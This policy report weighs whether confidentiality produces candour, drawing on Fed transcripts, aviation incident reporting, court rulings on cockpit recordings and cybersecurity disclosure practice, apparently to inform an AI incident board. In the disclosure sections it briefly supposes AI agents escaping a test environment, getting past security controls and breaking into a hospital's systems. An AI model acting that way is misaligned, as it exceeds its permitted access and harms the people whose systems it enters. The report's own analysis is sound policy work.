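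| Hansen and colleagues | Fed transcripts with names | Anyone | Five years | More data and fewer questions; newcomers conformed more but gained influence |
| Iaryczower and colleagues | Fed transcripts with names | Anyone | Five years | Less disagreement; estimated accuracy rose |
| Malesky and colleagues | Web pages on delegates' questions to ministers | Online newspaper readers | Short enough to affect re-election | No average effect; delegates spoke less where Internet use was high |
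| Harden and Kirkland | Legislative meetings | Anyone who attended | None | Almost no change in bills, budgets or party conflict |
| Fehrler and Hughes | Votes, or votes and discussion | Outside observers | None | Members pooled information less well |

None of these studies compared a short delay with a long one, so the evidence on delay comes from the Fed. Members there changed how they spoke even with a five-year delay. They could hardly have been worrying about the next day's markets, so Hansen and colleagues think the most likely reason is that members cared what people would later think of their expertise.

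A delay could still protect members from more immediate pressure. If Senator Markey's proposed AI board published its transcripts after five years, the length of a member's term, senators considering a member for a second term could read almost none of the transcripts from the first. The delay would also be longer than one four-year presidential term, though shorter than two. But by the time outsiders could check the board's reasoning, the AI model in question would probably be long out of use.

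The Bank of England publishes part of its rate-setting committee's deliberations. The committee used to debate freely on the first day of a meeting and read out prepared statements on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day after eight years, but none of the first. Hansen and colleagues approve of this arrangement because members have an incentive to prepare the statements well, and publishing them should do little harm to the debate. The drawback is that outsiders never see members change their minds.

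Before 1993, the Fed published summaries of the arguments without naming who made them, and members disagreed more openly. But outsiders also could not tell who had prepared well or who always leaned the same way, so members had less reason to do better. On a five-member AI board, removing the names might not hide much, since informed readers could often guess who had said what.

Career concerns seem to have mattered in most of these cases. At the Fed, newcomers changed the most, and Iaryczower and colleagues estimate that newcomers care more about their reputations. In Vietnam, delegates' careers depended on the party whose ministers they were questioning. Appointing experienced people with secure jobs should therefore reduce conformity, though it would probably also weaken the incentive to prepare.

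An AI board would fall somewhere between the two. Its members would not face a one-party state, but a president could dismiss them. The Fed's governors had 14-year terms, and their remarks stayed private for five years. Members of an AI board that met in public under the Sunshine Act would have neither protection, so they might hold back more than the Fed's members did.

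## Does confidentiality in aviation produce more candor?

Pilots and air traffic controllers report far more of their own mistakes when the authorities promise not to expose or punish them. Their reports have led to resurfaced runways, corrected charts and safer approach procedures, but it is much harder to show that the reports have reduced accidents.

### NASA as a go-between

In December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew and the controllers had understood an approach clearance differently. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after the same misunderstanding. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

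The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a program in 1975 to collect reports of near misses. It promised not to discipline people involved in the incidents, except for crimes, accidents and reckless or grossly negligent conduct. Few people submitted reports. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) explains that pilots' and controllers' organizations distrusted an agency that could punish their members, and believed it had manipulated or left out data in an earlier study of near collisions.

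The FAA then asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to take over. NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in April 1976. *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, by Reynard, its director in the 1990s, describes how it handled a report. A lawyer with aviation experience read it first. The lawyer sent reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the NTSB, with the reporter's name attached. Every other report went to a specialist in flying or air traffic control, who could telephone the reporter for more detail. The specialist then removed the strip bearing the reporter's name and mailed it back as proof of filing. Staff also deleted aircraft numbers and the names of people and companies.

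NASA aimed to finish this de-identification within 72 hours, and in the early years it destroyed the original form after 45 days. Specialists could not contact anyone but the reporter to check a story. To protect its sources, NASA left the reports unverified, which was one of the FAA's complaints.

Reynard distinguishes two kinds of immunity. Use immunity bars the FAA from punishing people on the basis of what they reported, though the agency can act on evidence it obtains elsewhere. Transactional immunity waives the penalty for the incident itself, however the FAA learns of it. Reynard thought a reporting system could conceivably start without transactional immunity but considered use immunity essential.

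The FAA came to dislike the waiver of penalties, which at first covered everybody involved in an incident once anyone had reported it. In 1979 its administrator, Langhorne Bond, told Congress that the agency had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977 but that the waiver had blocked 116 others. Bond also complained that at least one airline gave its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have broken a rule. Representative John Burton, who chaired the subcommittee overseeing the FAA, replied that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the agency did not ask NASA in time whether a report existed. He blamed the FAA's equipment or procedures for another 40%.

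They compromised on a waiver that, since July 1979, has covered only the person who files, who must prove they filed within ten days of the violation. The violation must be inadvertent, and the person must have no recent violation on record. The FAA can still investigate and record a violation, but it imposes no fine or suspension.

Reports to NASA increased after the waiver was narrowed, although pilots' groups had warned that they would fall sharply. NASA had been receiving a little over 5,000 a year. By the time Reynard wrote, after 19 years, the total had passed 297,000, an average of more than 15,000 a year. Some of the increase may have come from growth in air traffic and, presumably, wider awareness of the program. Eisenbraun had also predicted that more people would report the same incident, because a colleague's form no longer protected them. Even so, the figures suggest that people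 did not need the broadest form of immunity to report.

### Protections beyond NASA

Airlines run their own reporting programs. In an Aviation Safety Action Program, a committee with one member each from the airline, the pilots' union and the FAA decides by consensus how to respond to a pilot's report. Many airlines also analyze data that their aircraft record automatically on routine flights. Under Part 193 of the federal aviation regulations, in force since 2001, the FAA can promise not to release information that airlines share voluntarily through such programs. It may still use the information in a criminal investigation, act on a danger that nobody has corrected, or publish de-identified summaries to explain a new rule.

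The FAA resisted giving its safety data even to the NTSB, which investigates accidents, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The foundation agreed that airlines would stop reporting if they lost confidence in the system.

Congress protects cockpit conversations more strictly. Before a Delta flight crashed on takeoff in 1988, its pilots joked about the flight attendants' dating habits so the recorder would capture the jokes if they crashed. The released audio embarrassed the pilots and the airline, so Congress banned such releases, as NPR's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* recounts. Under 49 U.S.C. 1114, the NTSB may not release the audio, but it must publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant. It normally does so when it holds a hearing or releases most of its factual reports.

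In lawsuits, a companion law, 49 U.S.C. 1154, lets judges give the parties an unpublished recording only if they have reviewed it privately and decided that the published transcript is not enough for a fair trial. They must then forbid the parties to pass it on. The same law bars anyone from using the NTSB's report in a civil suit for damages. The board's rules apply this ban only to its conclusions and probable cause, so lawyers may still use the factual reports that staff write during an investigation.

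Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention protects a longer list of records, including witness statements, cockpit recordings, medical information, draft reports and the investigators' own analysis and opinions. A country may release these for purposes other than the investigation, such as a trial, only if its designated authority finds that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to this investigation and future ones. This test leaves a lot to judgment, and judges may disagree about whether a single release will frighten pilots everywhere or make no difference.

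In the European Union, Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, controllers, engineers and others to file reports, normally within 72 hours. In return, governments may not bring proceedings over an unintended breach of the law that they know about only from the report, unless national criminal law requires it. Employers may not punish staff on the basis of a report either. Neither protection covers willful misconduct or extreme disregard of an obvious risk. The authorities must keep names out of their databases.

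### What happened when the promises changed

In 1968 the FAA began offering immunity to people who reported near collisions, and it received more than 2,200 reports that year. Eisenbraun writes that the FAA revoked the immunity after about a year, that reports "fell dramatically" and that the agency abandoned the program in 1971 because so few were coming in. That account relies on what industry representatives told Congress, and it gives no yearly counts.

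The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated the airline business, gave a different explanation, concluding that three years of reports had become repetitive and that collecting more would serve no purpose. Both explanations may be true. But the industry witnesses who described the collapse were trying to save NASA's immunity provision, so their account needs some caution.

In May 1971 Norman Tebbit, a British member of Parliament and former airline pilot, asked for a trial period without disciplinary action (Hansard, 1971). The minister, Anthony Grant, refused, saying there was no evidence that possible discipline deterred pilots from reporting. Tebbit answered that air traffic controllers had told him it deterred them.

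NASA's takeover in 1976 is a better test of what people feared, because the FAA had waived penalties the year before and still received few reports. The number rose roughly tenfold after NASA began receiving them, according to testimony that Eisenbraun cites. According to Billings and colleagues at NASA, the new system received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, and 1,407 of them contained information relevant to safety. Trust in NASA was not the only change, because the pilots' organizations had also begun to recommend the program to their members. But the immunity was much the same as before, so it evidently mattered a great deal who received the reports.

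Near-collision reports also suggest that confidentiality produces more candor. NASA collected 2,856 confidential reports between July 1976 and November 1978, or nearly 1,200 a year, according to Time's *NASA advises pilots*. The FAA counted 568 in 1980, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Number of Pilot-Reported Near Midair Collisions (NMAC) by Degree of Hazard* (2012). The years and the counting rules differ, so the twofold gap is only a rough indication of how much pilots kept from the regulator.

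Denmark had the sharpest change in reporting. In 2000 the chairman of the country's air traffic controllers' association explained on national television that controllers kept quiet about their errors because they feared punishment and the press, which could obtain their reports under the freedom of information law. The next year Parliament passed a law that gave controllers who reported promptly immunity from punishment, except in cases such as accidents, sabotage or substance abuse, and required the authorities to keep their reports confidential. Reports to the air traffic control service rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year.

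Controllers cannot have started making sixty times as many mistakes, so most of these events must have gone unreported before. But parliament granted immunity and confidentiality at the same time as it made reporting a legal duty, with penalties for staying silent. The Danish figures therefore cannot separate the effect of these protections from that of the penalties. European legislators later combined protections and penalties in Regulation 376/2014.

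A sixtyfold increase probably also includes many minor events that nobody would have bothered to write up before. Reports of these events add information, but the gain in candor is less than sixtyfold.

### Are the reports candid?

The content of the reports is the best evidence that people don't file them just to gain protection while admitting little. Reynard found that people admitted human error in more than 70% of them and often described their own misunderstandings at length. NASA's James Kramer told Congress that pilots revealed mistakes to the reporting system that they would not mention to others.

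Few of them seem to have filed reports to escape punishment. NASA's staff checked about 3,300 of the FAA's 1978 inquiries about whether a report existed for a particular incident and found a match for 175, just over 5%. NASA estimated that only about 3% of all reports concerned matters in which the FAA was pursuing enforcement. Someone who is not under investigation has less need for immunity, so most people who filed reports presumably had other reasons.

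NASA tried to give reporters a reason to keep writing. Reynard describes how each one received a letter of thanks, two blank forms, the latest safety bulletin and sometimes a personal note. He thought people would stop writing if they saw no results. According to an account the FAA publishes, another major reason for the program's success was the industry advisory committee, which helped run it from the start. Protection was part of a relationship that took work to maintain, and a legal promise alone might have achieved less, as it did for the FAA in 1975.

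The program's reports also have gaps. In the program's early years, nearly all reports came from pilots and controllers, and those from private flying mostly concerned sophisticated aircraft with professional crews. People who never report may make different errors from those who do.

### Did flying become safer?

Some reports clearly led to safety changes. One pilot, flying by sight on a moonless night near Las Vegas, let controllers steer him at 3,500 feet through an area where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800. He had to ask at least three times before anyone told him the minimum. After a second report described the same problem, NASA alerted the FAA, which changed its procedures there. NASA issued 130 such alerts in the reporting program's first quarter and received responses to 108. The FAA and others were acting on 70 of them.

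FAA officials were less impressed. Bond said all the agency's regional directors thought the reports had told them nothing significant they did not already know. The committee that advised NASA on the program strongly supported it, but conceded in 1979 that the program had not yet caused significant changes in the organizations that run the aviation system.

Reynard believed that the program had prevented accidents but accepted that nobody can document an accident that did not happen. Counting near misses does not solve this problem, because the count can rise either when flying becomes more dangerous or when people report more willingly. After US controllers went on strike in 1981 and the government fired most of them, the FAA cited falling near-collision figures as evidence that flying was still safe. A consumer group obtained the original reports and found that many had never reached the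 database. According to Moore (1987), in *Aviation Safety*, the FAA then raised its 1983 count from 286 to 475 and its 1984 count from 299 to 589. It also said that near-collision reports had no statistical correlation with actual collisions.

The official figures fell after that, as the Bureau of Transportation Statistics records.

| Near collisions that pilots reported to the FAA | 1985 | 2005 | Change |
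|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 180 | 14 | −92% |
| Potential | 423 | 75 | −82% |
| No hazard | 133 | 20 | −85% |
| Unclassified | 22 | 29 | +32% |
| Total | 758 | 138 | −82% |

Critical cases, in which aircraft passed within 100 feet of each other, fell the most. This fits a real improvement, since trivial cases would probably have disappeared first if pilots had merely lost interest in reporting. US airliners also had to carry collision-avoidance equipment from the end of 1993. But several of the 29 unclassified reports in 2005 could have been critical, and we cannot tell from the table how much confidential reporting contributed.

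More recently, the trend in NASA's figures has reversed. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Airline Close Calls* quotes a *New York Times* investigation, which found that near misses in the NASA database had more than doubled in a decade. The newspaper could not tell whether flying had become more dangerous or people were reporting more.

Information also has to reach someone who will act on it. Linda Connell, then the system's director, told InvestigateWest that staff read every report within three days but fully processed only 20% of them because the budget had not risen since 1997. A study led by Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University found a similar problem at US airlines, which learned well from accidents but ignored too many near misses, according to Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren't Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016). According to Georgetown University's account of the study, managers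 can read a near miss as proof that their safeguards work or as a sign of weakness.

Protecting reporters did not make the FAA act on the existing safety data before the January 2025 collision near Washington. NTSB investigators found more than 15,000 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when an airliner and a helicopter near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In September 2026, the NTSB judged the FAA's replies to 11 of its 33 recommendations from that inquiry unacceptable (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are 'unacceptable'*). Public criticism might add pressure, but it had not secured satisfactory answers to those 11 recommendations either.

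### When courts want the evidence

Promises of confidentiality are weakest when somebody sues. In August 2006 a Comair jet crashed in Lexington, Kentucky, after its pilots tried to take off from the wrong runway, which was too short. Of the 50 people on board, 49 died. The victims' families asked for reports that Comair pilots had filed under the airline's Aviation Safety Action Program. Comair argued that pilots would stop reporting if the court released them.

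The federal court in *In re Air Crash at Lexington* (2008) rejected the argument. Congress had restricted what the FAA could release but had not created a privilege for airlines in private lawsuits, and the judge declined to create one. A federal court in Florida had granted a qualified privilege to similar reports in 1997, in a case over an American Airlines crash in Colombia. Pilots therefore could not know whether a court would protect what they wrote. In 2012 Congress exempted these reports from public records requests to the FAA, but it did not give airlines a privilege in court.

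Airlines elsewhere warn their pilots about this. In its reporting policy, Air Canada promises confidentiality except where it conflicts with the law or with an order from a court or tribunal, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. In a leading case, passengers sued after an Air Canada jet landed short of the runway at Halifax in 2015, and they asked for the cockpit recording over the objection of Canada's Transportation Safety Board. In 2022 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order giving the parties the recording under conditions of confidentiality, because the pilots could not remember important details and the recording could fill the gaps.

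In lawsuits over crashes, American courts must exclude the NTSB's conclusions, but English courts can admit those of the Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB). After a passenger died in the 2011 crash of a Tiger Moth biplane, the passenger's family sued the pilot and relied on the AAIB's report. In *Hoyle v Rogers* (2014), the Court of Appeal let them use it, including the inspectors' expert opinions, and left the judge to decide how much weight it deserved. The government and the International Air Transport Association had intervened to warn that witnesses would become less forthcoming if litigants could use AAIB reports, but the court was not persuaded.

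In another British case, the High Court upheld the protection of a cockpit recording. A helicopter crash in Norfolk in 2014 killed Lord Ballyedmond and three others, and the coroner investigating the deaths ordered the AAIB to hand over the recording. In 2016 the High Court ruled that the coroner had no power to do so, because only the High Court could apply the balancing test. The Lord Chief Justice added that a coroner should not normally reinvestigate an accident unless credible evidence showed that the AAIB's work was incomplete or flawed.

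On the same day the High Court ruled on a request from police investigating the 2015 Shoreham air show crash, in which a jet killed 11 people on the ground. It released the cockpit film but not the pilot's statements to the AAIB. The judges thought that releasing the statements would make future witnesses less candid, whereas the cameras would have recorded the same pictures regardless of who might see them later.

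The distinction is sensible, but pilots' unions would dispute how widely it applies. A cockpit microphone also records what people choose to say, and a crew that expects strangers to listen may talk less while flying. This is part of why American law protects the audio more firmly than most other evidence.

### The voices in the spectrogram

In May 2026 a technical document defeated that protection. UPS flight 2976 had crashed in Louisville, Kentucky, in November 2025, killing its three pilots and 12 people on the ground. Investigators heard a high-pitched ringing on the cockpit recording that they could not identify. They made a spectrogram, an image showing how strong each sound frequency is over time, and put it in the public docket during a two-day hearing.

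Scott Manley, an engineer and YouTuber, said online that the NTSB might have released the audio by accident. Some of his followers took this as a challenge. John McElhone, who runs a small company that makes electrical turbines, told NPR that he turned the image back into sound in about ten minutes with AI coding tools. He did not publish the result, but others did. Skores's *A PDF let the internet hear the final words in the cockpit* reports that the clips covered the last 30 seconds of the flight.

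The NTSB took its entire docket system offline, including files on thousands of unrelated accidents. It said in a notice, *Docket Status*, that advances in image recognition and computation had made the reconstruction possible. A spokesperson told Skores that nobody at the agency had known that anyone could recreate audio from a picture. Homendy, the board's chair, called the posts "deeply troubling", and the board urged social media companies to remove them.

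Most of the dockets came back within days, including the one on the UPS crash. On May 30 NPR reported that 41 were still under review. The NTSB said it was evaluating further safeguards but had not announced a permanent change to what it publishes. It continued to publish written accounts of cockpit conversations. In September, after an Amazon cargo plane overran a runway and five people died, the board planned to release a readout from the cockpit recorder, according to ABC News' *NTSB to release readout from cockpit voice recorder* (2026).

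The episode exposed a weakness in redaction that no change to the law on cockpit audio would fix. The staff withheld the recording exactly as Congress required, but then published a picture that contained much of the same information. Investigators now have to consider what software might recover from a document years after they publish it. But taking everything down meant that, for a short time, nobody outside the board could check the evidence behind any of its findings.

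Manley, who is also a pilot, agreed that the NTSB should not have published the image. He also said the pilots sounded calmer and more professional in the reconstruction than he had expected from the transcript. A transcript protects the crew's privacy, but it can make them look worse.

### Protected sources, public votes

Confidentiality protections in American aviation are strongest when nobody has been hurt. NASA passes any report about an accident to the NTSB with the reporter's name attached. After a major crash, witness interviews usually go into the public docket, and lawyers can use the factual material. Congress made firm exceptions for cockpit audio and for the board's conclusions, which litigants may not use as evidence.

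That ban addresses one reason investigators might hold back. A board member who says in public that a pilot or manufacturer caused a crash knows the board's finding cannot decide a damages suit. Congress gave members this protection while keeping their meetings open, except for the private discussions it has allowed since 2018.

The international rules are more protective, since Annex 13 covers investigators' analysis and opinions as well as the evidence. The British AAIB also analyzes evidence and forms its opinions in private. Supporters of closed deliberation can therefore cite aviation too, but not its reporting figures, which concern pilots and controllers rather than investigators. In the United States, pilots who report near misses to NASA can remain anonymous, but NTSB members must vote in public on any finding that blames a pilot for a crash. Nobody appears to have measured whether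 British inspectors speak more candidly to each other than NTSB members do in public.

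## What has security incident response learned about disclosure?

Companies usually fix security flaws sooner when researchers publish them, and a short period of secrecy before publication gives companies time to prepare a fix. Secrecy after a break-in has worked less well. Many companies now have their investigators write down as little as possible, because a report could end up in court.

### Telling the vendor first

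In the 1990s, someone who found a flaw in a program could report it privately to the company that made it, which might do nothing for months. They could also publish the details at once, but attackers might use the flaw before anybody had a fix. Most of the industry eventually settled on coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells the party able to fix the flaw, and tells the public after a fix or an agreed deadline.

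The deadline matters because a vendor that could postpone publication indefinitely would have little reason to hurry. The CERT Coordination Center, a clearinghouse for flaw reports at Carnegie Mellon University, has traditionally published after 45 days even if the vendor has no fix. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gave vendors 90 days under the rules it adopted in 2021. If a vendor met the deadline, the team held back the technical details until 30 days after the fix, so that users could install it. If attackers were already using the flaw, the vendor had only seven days.

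When a flaw affects many companies, they often agree on an embargo, a promise not to disclose it before a common date. Embargoes are hard to keep. In June 2017 Project Zero told chipmakers about Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the way processors guess which instructions they will need next. The companies planned to announce the flaws on January 9, 2018, but did so six days early because outsiders had noticed unusual changes to the Linux operating system and worked out much of the problem. Whoever runs an embargo also decides who learns of the flaw early. Intel warned some large customers before the announcement but not the US government.

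Coordinated disclosure assumes that somebody can fix the problem. This is true of some AI incidents. If an agent escapes through a badly configured test environment, for example, the developer can repair the environment. But if the problem comes from the training of a model that anyone can download, the developer cannot recall the copies, and a disclosure deadline will not get them all fixed.

### Publishing that a flaw exists, or how to exploit it

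A security warning can announce that a flaw exists, name the affected product, explain how the flaw works, or include code that exploits it. Users mostly need to know which product is affected and what to do about it, while attackers gain most from the explanation and the code. A vendor that releases a fix cannot fully hide how the flaw works, because anyone can compare the old version of the program with the repaired one and see what changed.

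Project Zero began a trial in July 2025 that relies on this difference. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it would publish the names of the vendor and the product, the date of its report and the deadline, but no technical details. Other companies that build on the product could then ask when the fix was coming.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that its researchers had found with an AI model. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other improves on known attacks against a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so explaining them put nobody at immediate risk.

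Openness about the method also lets other people check the claim. According to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, a complete attack like the one on HAWK is extremely easy to verify because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. A subtle speedup like the AES result is harder to verify. A computer-checked proof helps, but experts still have to confirm that it proves the right theorem.

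OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) disclosed far less in their joint statement of December 5. Researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They saw no immediate threat to the public, and said the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers did not share the problem. They withheld the names of the vulnerable algorithms, their methods, and the exact dates of the discoveries. They had told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

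This resembles coordinated disclosure, except that no single vendor can fix the flaw. Everyone who relies on the affected cryptography has to move to the newer standards, which can take years. The two companies now plan to move their own systems by the first half of 2027, and their critical systems sooner. They set no date for publishing the methods. Defenders can start without knowing the methods, because the advice is the same whichever algorithm is weak, but knowing which one it is would help them decide which systems to move first.

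The methods may not stay secret for as long as the slowest organizations need to migrate. Two laboratories found weaknesses independently within months, and the statement itself warns that "American labs are not the only research labs". This is also a good reason to hurry the migration.

Outsiders also cannot check the companies' claim that they reported the weaknesses "promptly", because the companies have not published the dates. They may have a good reason to withhold them, since a rival could use the dates to work out which model was capable of the discovery. That reason will be weaker once the migration is over, and an investigator could then publish the dates.

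*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the confusing week that ended with the announcement. On Monday, Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on encryption standards built for the quantum era. This attack was unrelated to the later disclosure. On Wednesday, the National Security Agency urged an immediate acceleration of encryption upgrades, citing private reports from AI companies. The same day, it and two other government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Even security experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was. Bitcoin plunged, and a US official assured people that they did not need to hoard food.

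The government could have avoided some of this without revealing anything useful to attackers. It first issued an urgent warning, and people had to guess what was at risk. An AI incident board that published an early warning would need to say in the same announcement how serious the danger was and what users should do.

### Does disclosure change behavior?

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora et al., 2010) measured how quickly vendors fixed flaws before and after the flaws became public, using records from the CERT Coordination Center and the security website SecurityFocus. Disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. For example, a vendor with a 1% chance of releasing a fix each day has an even chance of releasing it within 69 days. If disclosure raises the daily chance to 2.5%, that falls to about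 27 days.

Vendors also moved faster on more severe flaws, and open-source projects were quicker than companies that keep their code private. The published flaws weren't a random sample, so some of the difference could come from the kind of flaw that becomes public early. But Arora and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second set of data.

Publicity also helps attackers. In a 2004 paper, members of the same group found that attacks became more frequent after disclosure and then declined over time. The two results support the usual compromise, in which the vendor has time to prepare a fix privately but knows that disclosure will follow.

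Data breach laws provide a simpler test of disclosure, because they make companies tell people that someone has taken their personal data but usually not how it happened. California's law, the first, took effect in 2003, and every state had one by 2018. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used the different adoption dates to compare states with and without a law. They used identity theft complaints made to the Federal Trade Commission between 2002 and 2009, and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. Their estimate in an earlier version, with fewer years of data, was just under 2%.

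Complaints are an imperfect measure of theft, because a breach notice may lead someone to check their accounts, discover a theft and report it. That would make notification laws look less effective than they are. The laws might help by prompting customers to protect themselves or by embarrassing companies into better security, but there is little evidence for the second effect. In a 2023 working paper, Vaaler and Greenwood found no drop in the number or size of breaches after states adopted these laws.

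A public notice that a company's AI agent had broken into a hospital's computers would let the hospital's patients take precautions. But other AI developers would need to know why it happened, and the breach laws give little reason to think they would learn that from a bare notice.

### Findings that nobody writes down

Companies that are hacked often hire a forensic firm to find out how the attackers got in. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) examines what happens when lawyers take charge of this work, based on 69 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others between 2020 and 2022.

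In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, including those with consultants the lawyer relies on. Work-product immunity protects documents that a party prepares because it expects a lawsuit. An ordinary technical investigation qualifies for neither, so companies that want protection have their lawyers hire the forensic firm and direct its work. The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike reported that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020.

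A 2019 breach at Capital One exposed the data of 100 million customers. The day after discovering it, the bank hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and together they hired the forensic firm Mandiant to investigate under the lawyers' direction. Mandiant wrote a report on the timeline, the controls that had failed and the repairs the bank should make. Customers sued, and in 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give them the report.

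The court found that the bank had not shown that the report would have been different if the bank had not expected a lawsuit. It noted that Mandiant had a contract with the bank before the breach, and that the bank had shared the report with technical and management staff. Sharing the findings with people who could act on them therefore weakened the bank's case for keeping them confidential.

Lawyers responded by asking for less in writing. None of the 23 lawyers Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed always encouraged a written report, and about half routinely told forensic firms not to write one. One lawyer said that about 75% of cases produced a written report before the ruling and at most 25% did afterward. A forensic investigator said that under 5% of cases had a formal report, "because in such a report we would have to document all the screw ups."

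When lawyers do allow a report, they edit it heavily. One told investigators to use "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator recalled arguing with lawyers for two or three days because they did not want a report to call a server vulnerable. Many lawyers keep recommendations out of writing. If an investigator lists nine improvements and the client makes only three, lawyers for customers who sue after the next breach can quote the other six.

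The company then has trouble learning from its own breach. An IT manager who wants money for a new safeguard has no document showing that outside experts recommended it. Employees leave and take what they heard with them. One investigator pointed out that nobody can read 7,000 network addresses aloud, and others said that lawyers garbled technical advice when passing it on. Insurers told the researchers they learned too little from these conversations to improve their risk estimates.

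The reports that exist are also a biased sample. Lawyers are more willing to allow a report when the company had good defenses and was unlucky than when it was careless, so the worst failures are the least documented.

Some lawyers defended the practice because they thought oral briefings were enough and forensic firms often padded their recommendations to sell more services. Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews cannot show how common each practice is across the industry, and they did not measure whether companies without reports suffered more breaches later. But they sent a summary of their findings to everyone they had interviewed, and the replies led to only minor changes. Few cyber incidents end in a lawsuit, so companies may be giving up a great deal to avoid a fairly small risk. Schwarcz and colleagues suspect that some law firms stress this risk because doing so keeps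 them in charge.

These findings complicate the argument that confidentiality produces candor. The companies used a form of secrecy, and their investigators ended up saying less. The protection was uncertain and applied only if an investigation looked like legal work, so people shaped their investigations accordingly. But the lawyers were clearly afraid of exposure, and the order to release one report led other companies to write fewer. A rule that made every internal report public would probably make companies even more reluctant to write them.

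Fear of exposure does not always stop companies from looking for security weaknesses, though. Courts rarely protect the security assessments that companies commission before a breach from disclosure. Lawyers sometimes have these assessments toned down, and one told a forensic firm to leave an alarming one in draft. Yet most interviewees thought companies still commissioned them, because the value of finding weaknesses outweighed the legal risk.

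Schwarcz and colleagues propose separating an investigation's two functions. A new privilege would protect the work of responding to an incident, and a company would keep it even after sharing its findings with insurers or regulators. In return, the company would have to publish standardized facts about the breach, which regulators and customers' lawyers could use. This resembles the rule in American aviation, where litigants can use the NTSB's factual reports but not its conclusions.

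For AI, this means the power to demand documents may achieve less than it seems to. A board that subpoenas a developer's internal report may find that none exists because the developer's lawyers prevented anyone from writing one. The board would also need to question the engineers, and Congress might have to require developers to record their findings.

Forensic investigators soften their wording because the lawyer who controls their work tells them to, and because a customer could sue their client over what they write. Members of a public board aren't paid to protect the company, so they would be under less of this pressure even if they deliberated in public.

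### Legal protection for sharing threat information

Two federal laws protect companies that share information about attacks. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers defensive measures and "cyber threat indicators", such as details of the tools an attacker used. A company that shares them keeps any legal privilege and has some protection from liability. When it shares with the federal government, it generally has to use a particular Homeland Security channel, and it must remove personal information. A 2022 law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents provides similar protections.

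These protections are narrow. Schwarcz and colleagues point out that a company can still face a lawsuit over the breach itself, in which customers may obtain the same information by other means. The laws also do little to help a company share its findings with insurers or auditors, and neither law helps if nobody has written the findings down.

The 2015 law is also close to expiring. It has lapsed several times in the past two years, and its latest short extension runs to December 11, 2026. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in November that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it through 2035 as part of the annual defense bill. Senator Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the responsible committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll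 Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). The Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a multi-year renewal. On December 8 the House introduced a spending bill with another short extension (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). A longer renewal may become easier next year, when Democrats take control of the Senate and Paul is due to give up the chair.

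AI security specialists want better ways to share security information. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks possible improvements using input from more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere. Trusted systems for sharing threat intelligence, incident reports and security lessons ranked second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI, and sixth in cost-effectiveness.

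The 2015 law would cover only part of what they want to share. If an agent got past a security control, a description of its technique would probably count as a threat indicator, but an account of how the developer trained the agent or who ignored a warning about it probably would not. Investigators would often need that account most, and companies would have the least legal protection for sharing it.

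### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The Cyber Safety Review Board, the federal government's main attempt to learn from security failures in public, completed three reviews. It deliberated in private and published its conclusions. It had no subpoena power, so companies chose whether to cooperate. Its 15 members were senior government officials and industry security specialists who all had other jobs, and they recused themselves from cases in which they had a conflict of interest.

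| Subject | Published | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Log4j, a flaw in a free logging tool that programs around the world use | July 2022 | Vulnerable copies would remain in use for years, perhaps a decade or longer |
| Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers, some of them teenagers, who extorted well-known companies | August 2023 | The hackers succeeded with simple methods, such as taking over phone numbers to intercept login codes |
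| Microsoft's online email service, from which hackers linked to China took US officials' messages | April 2024 | Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion, and its security culture needed an overhaul |

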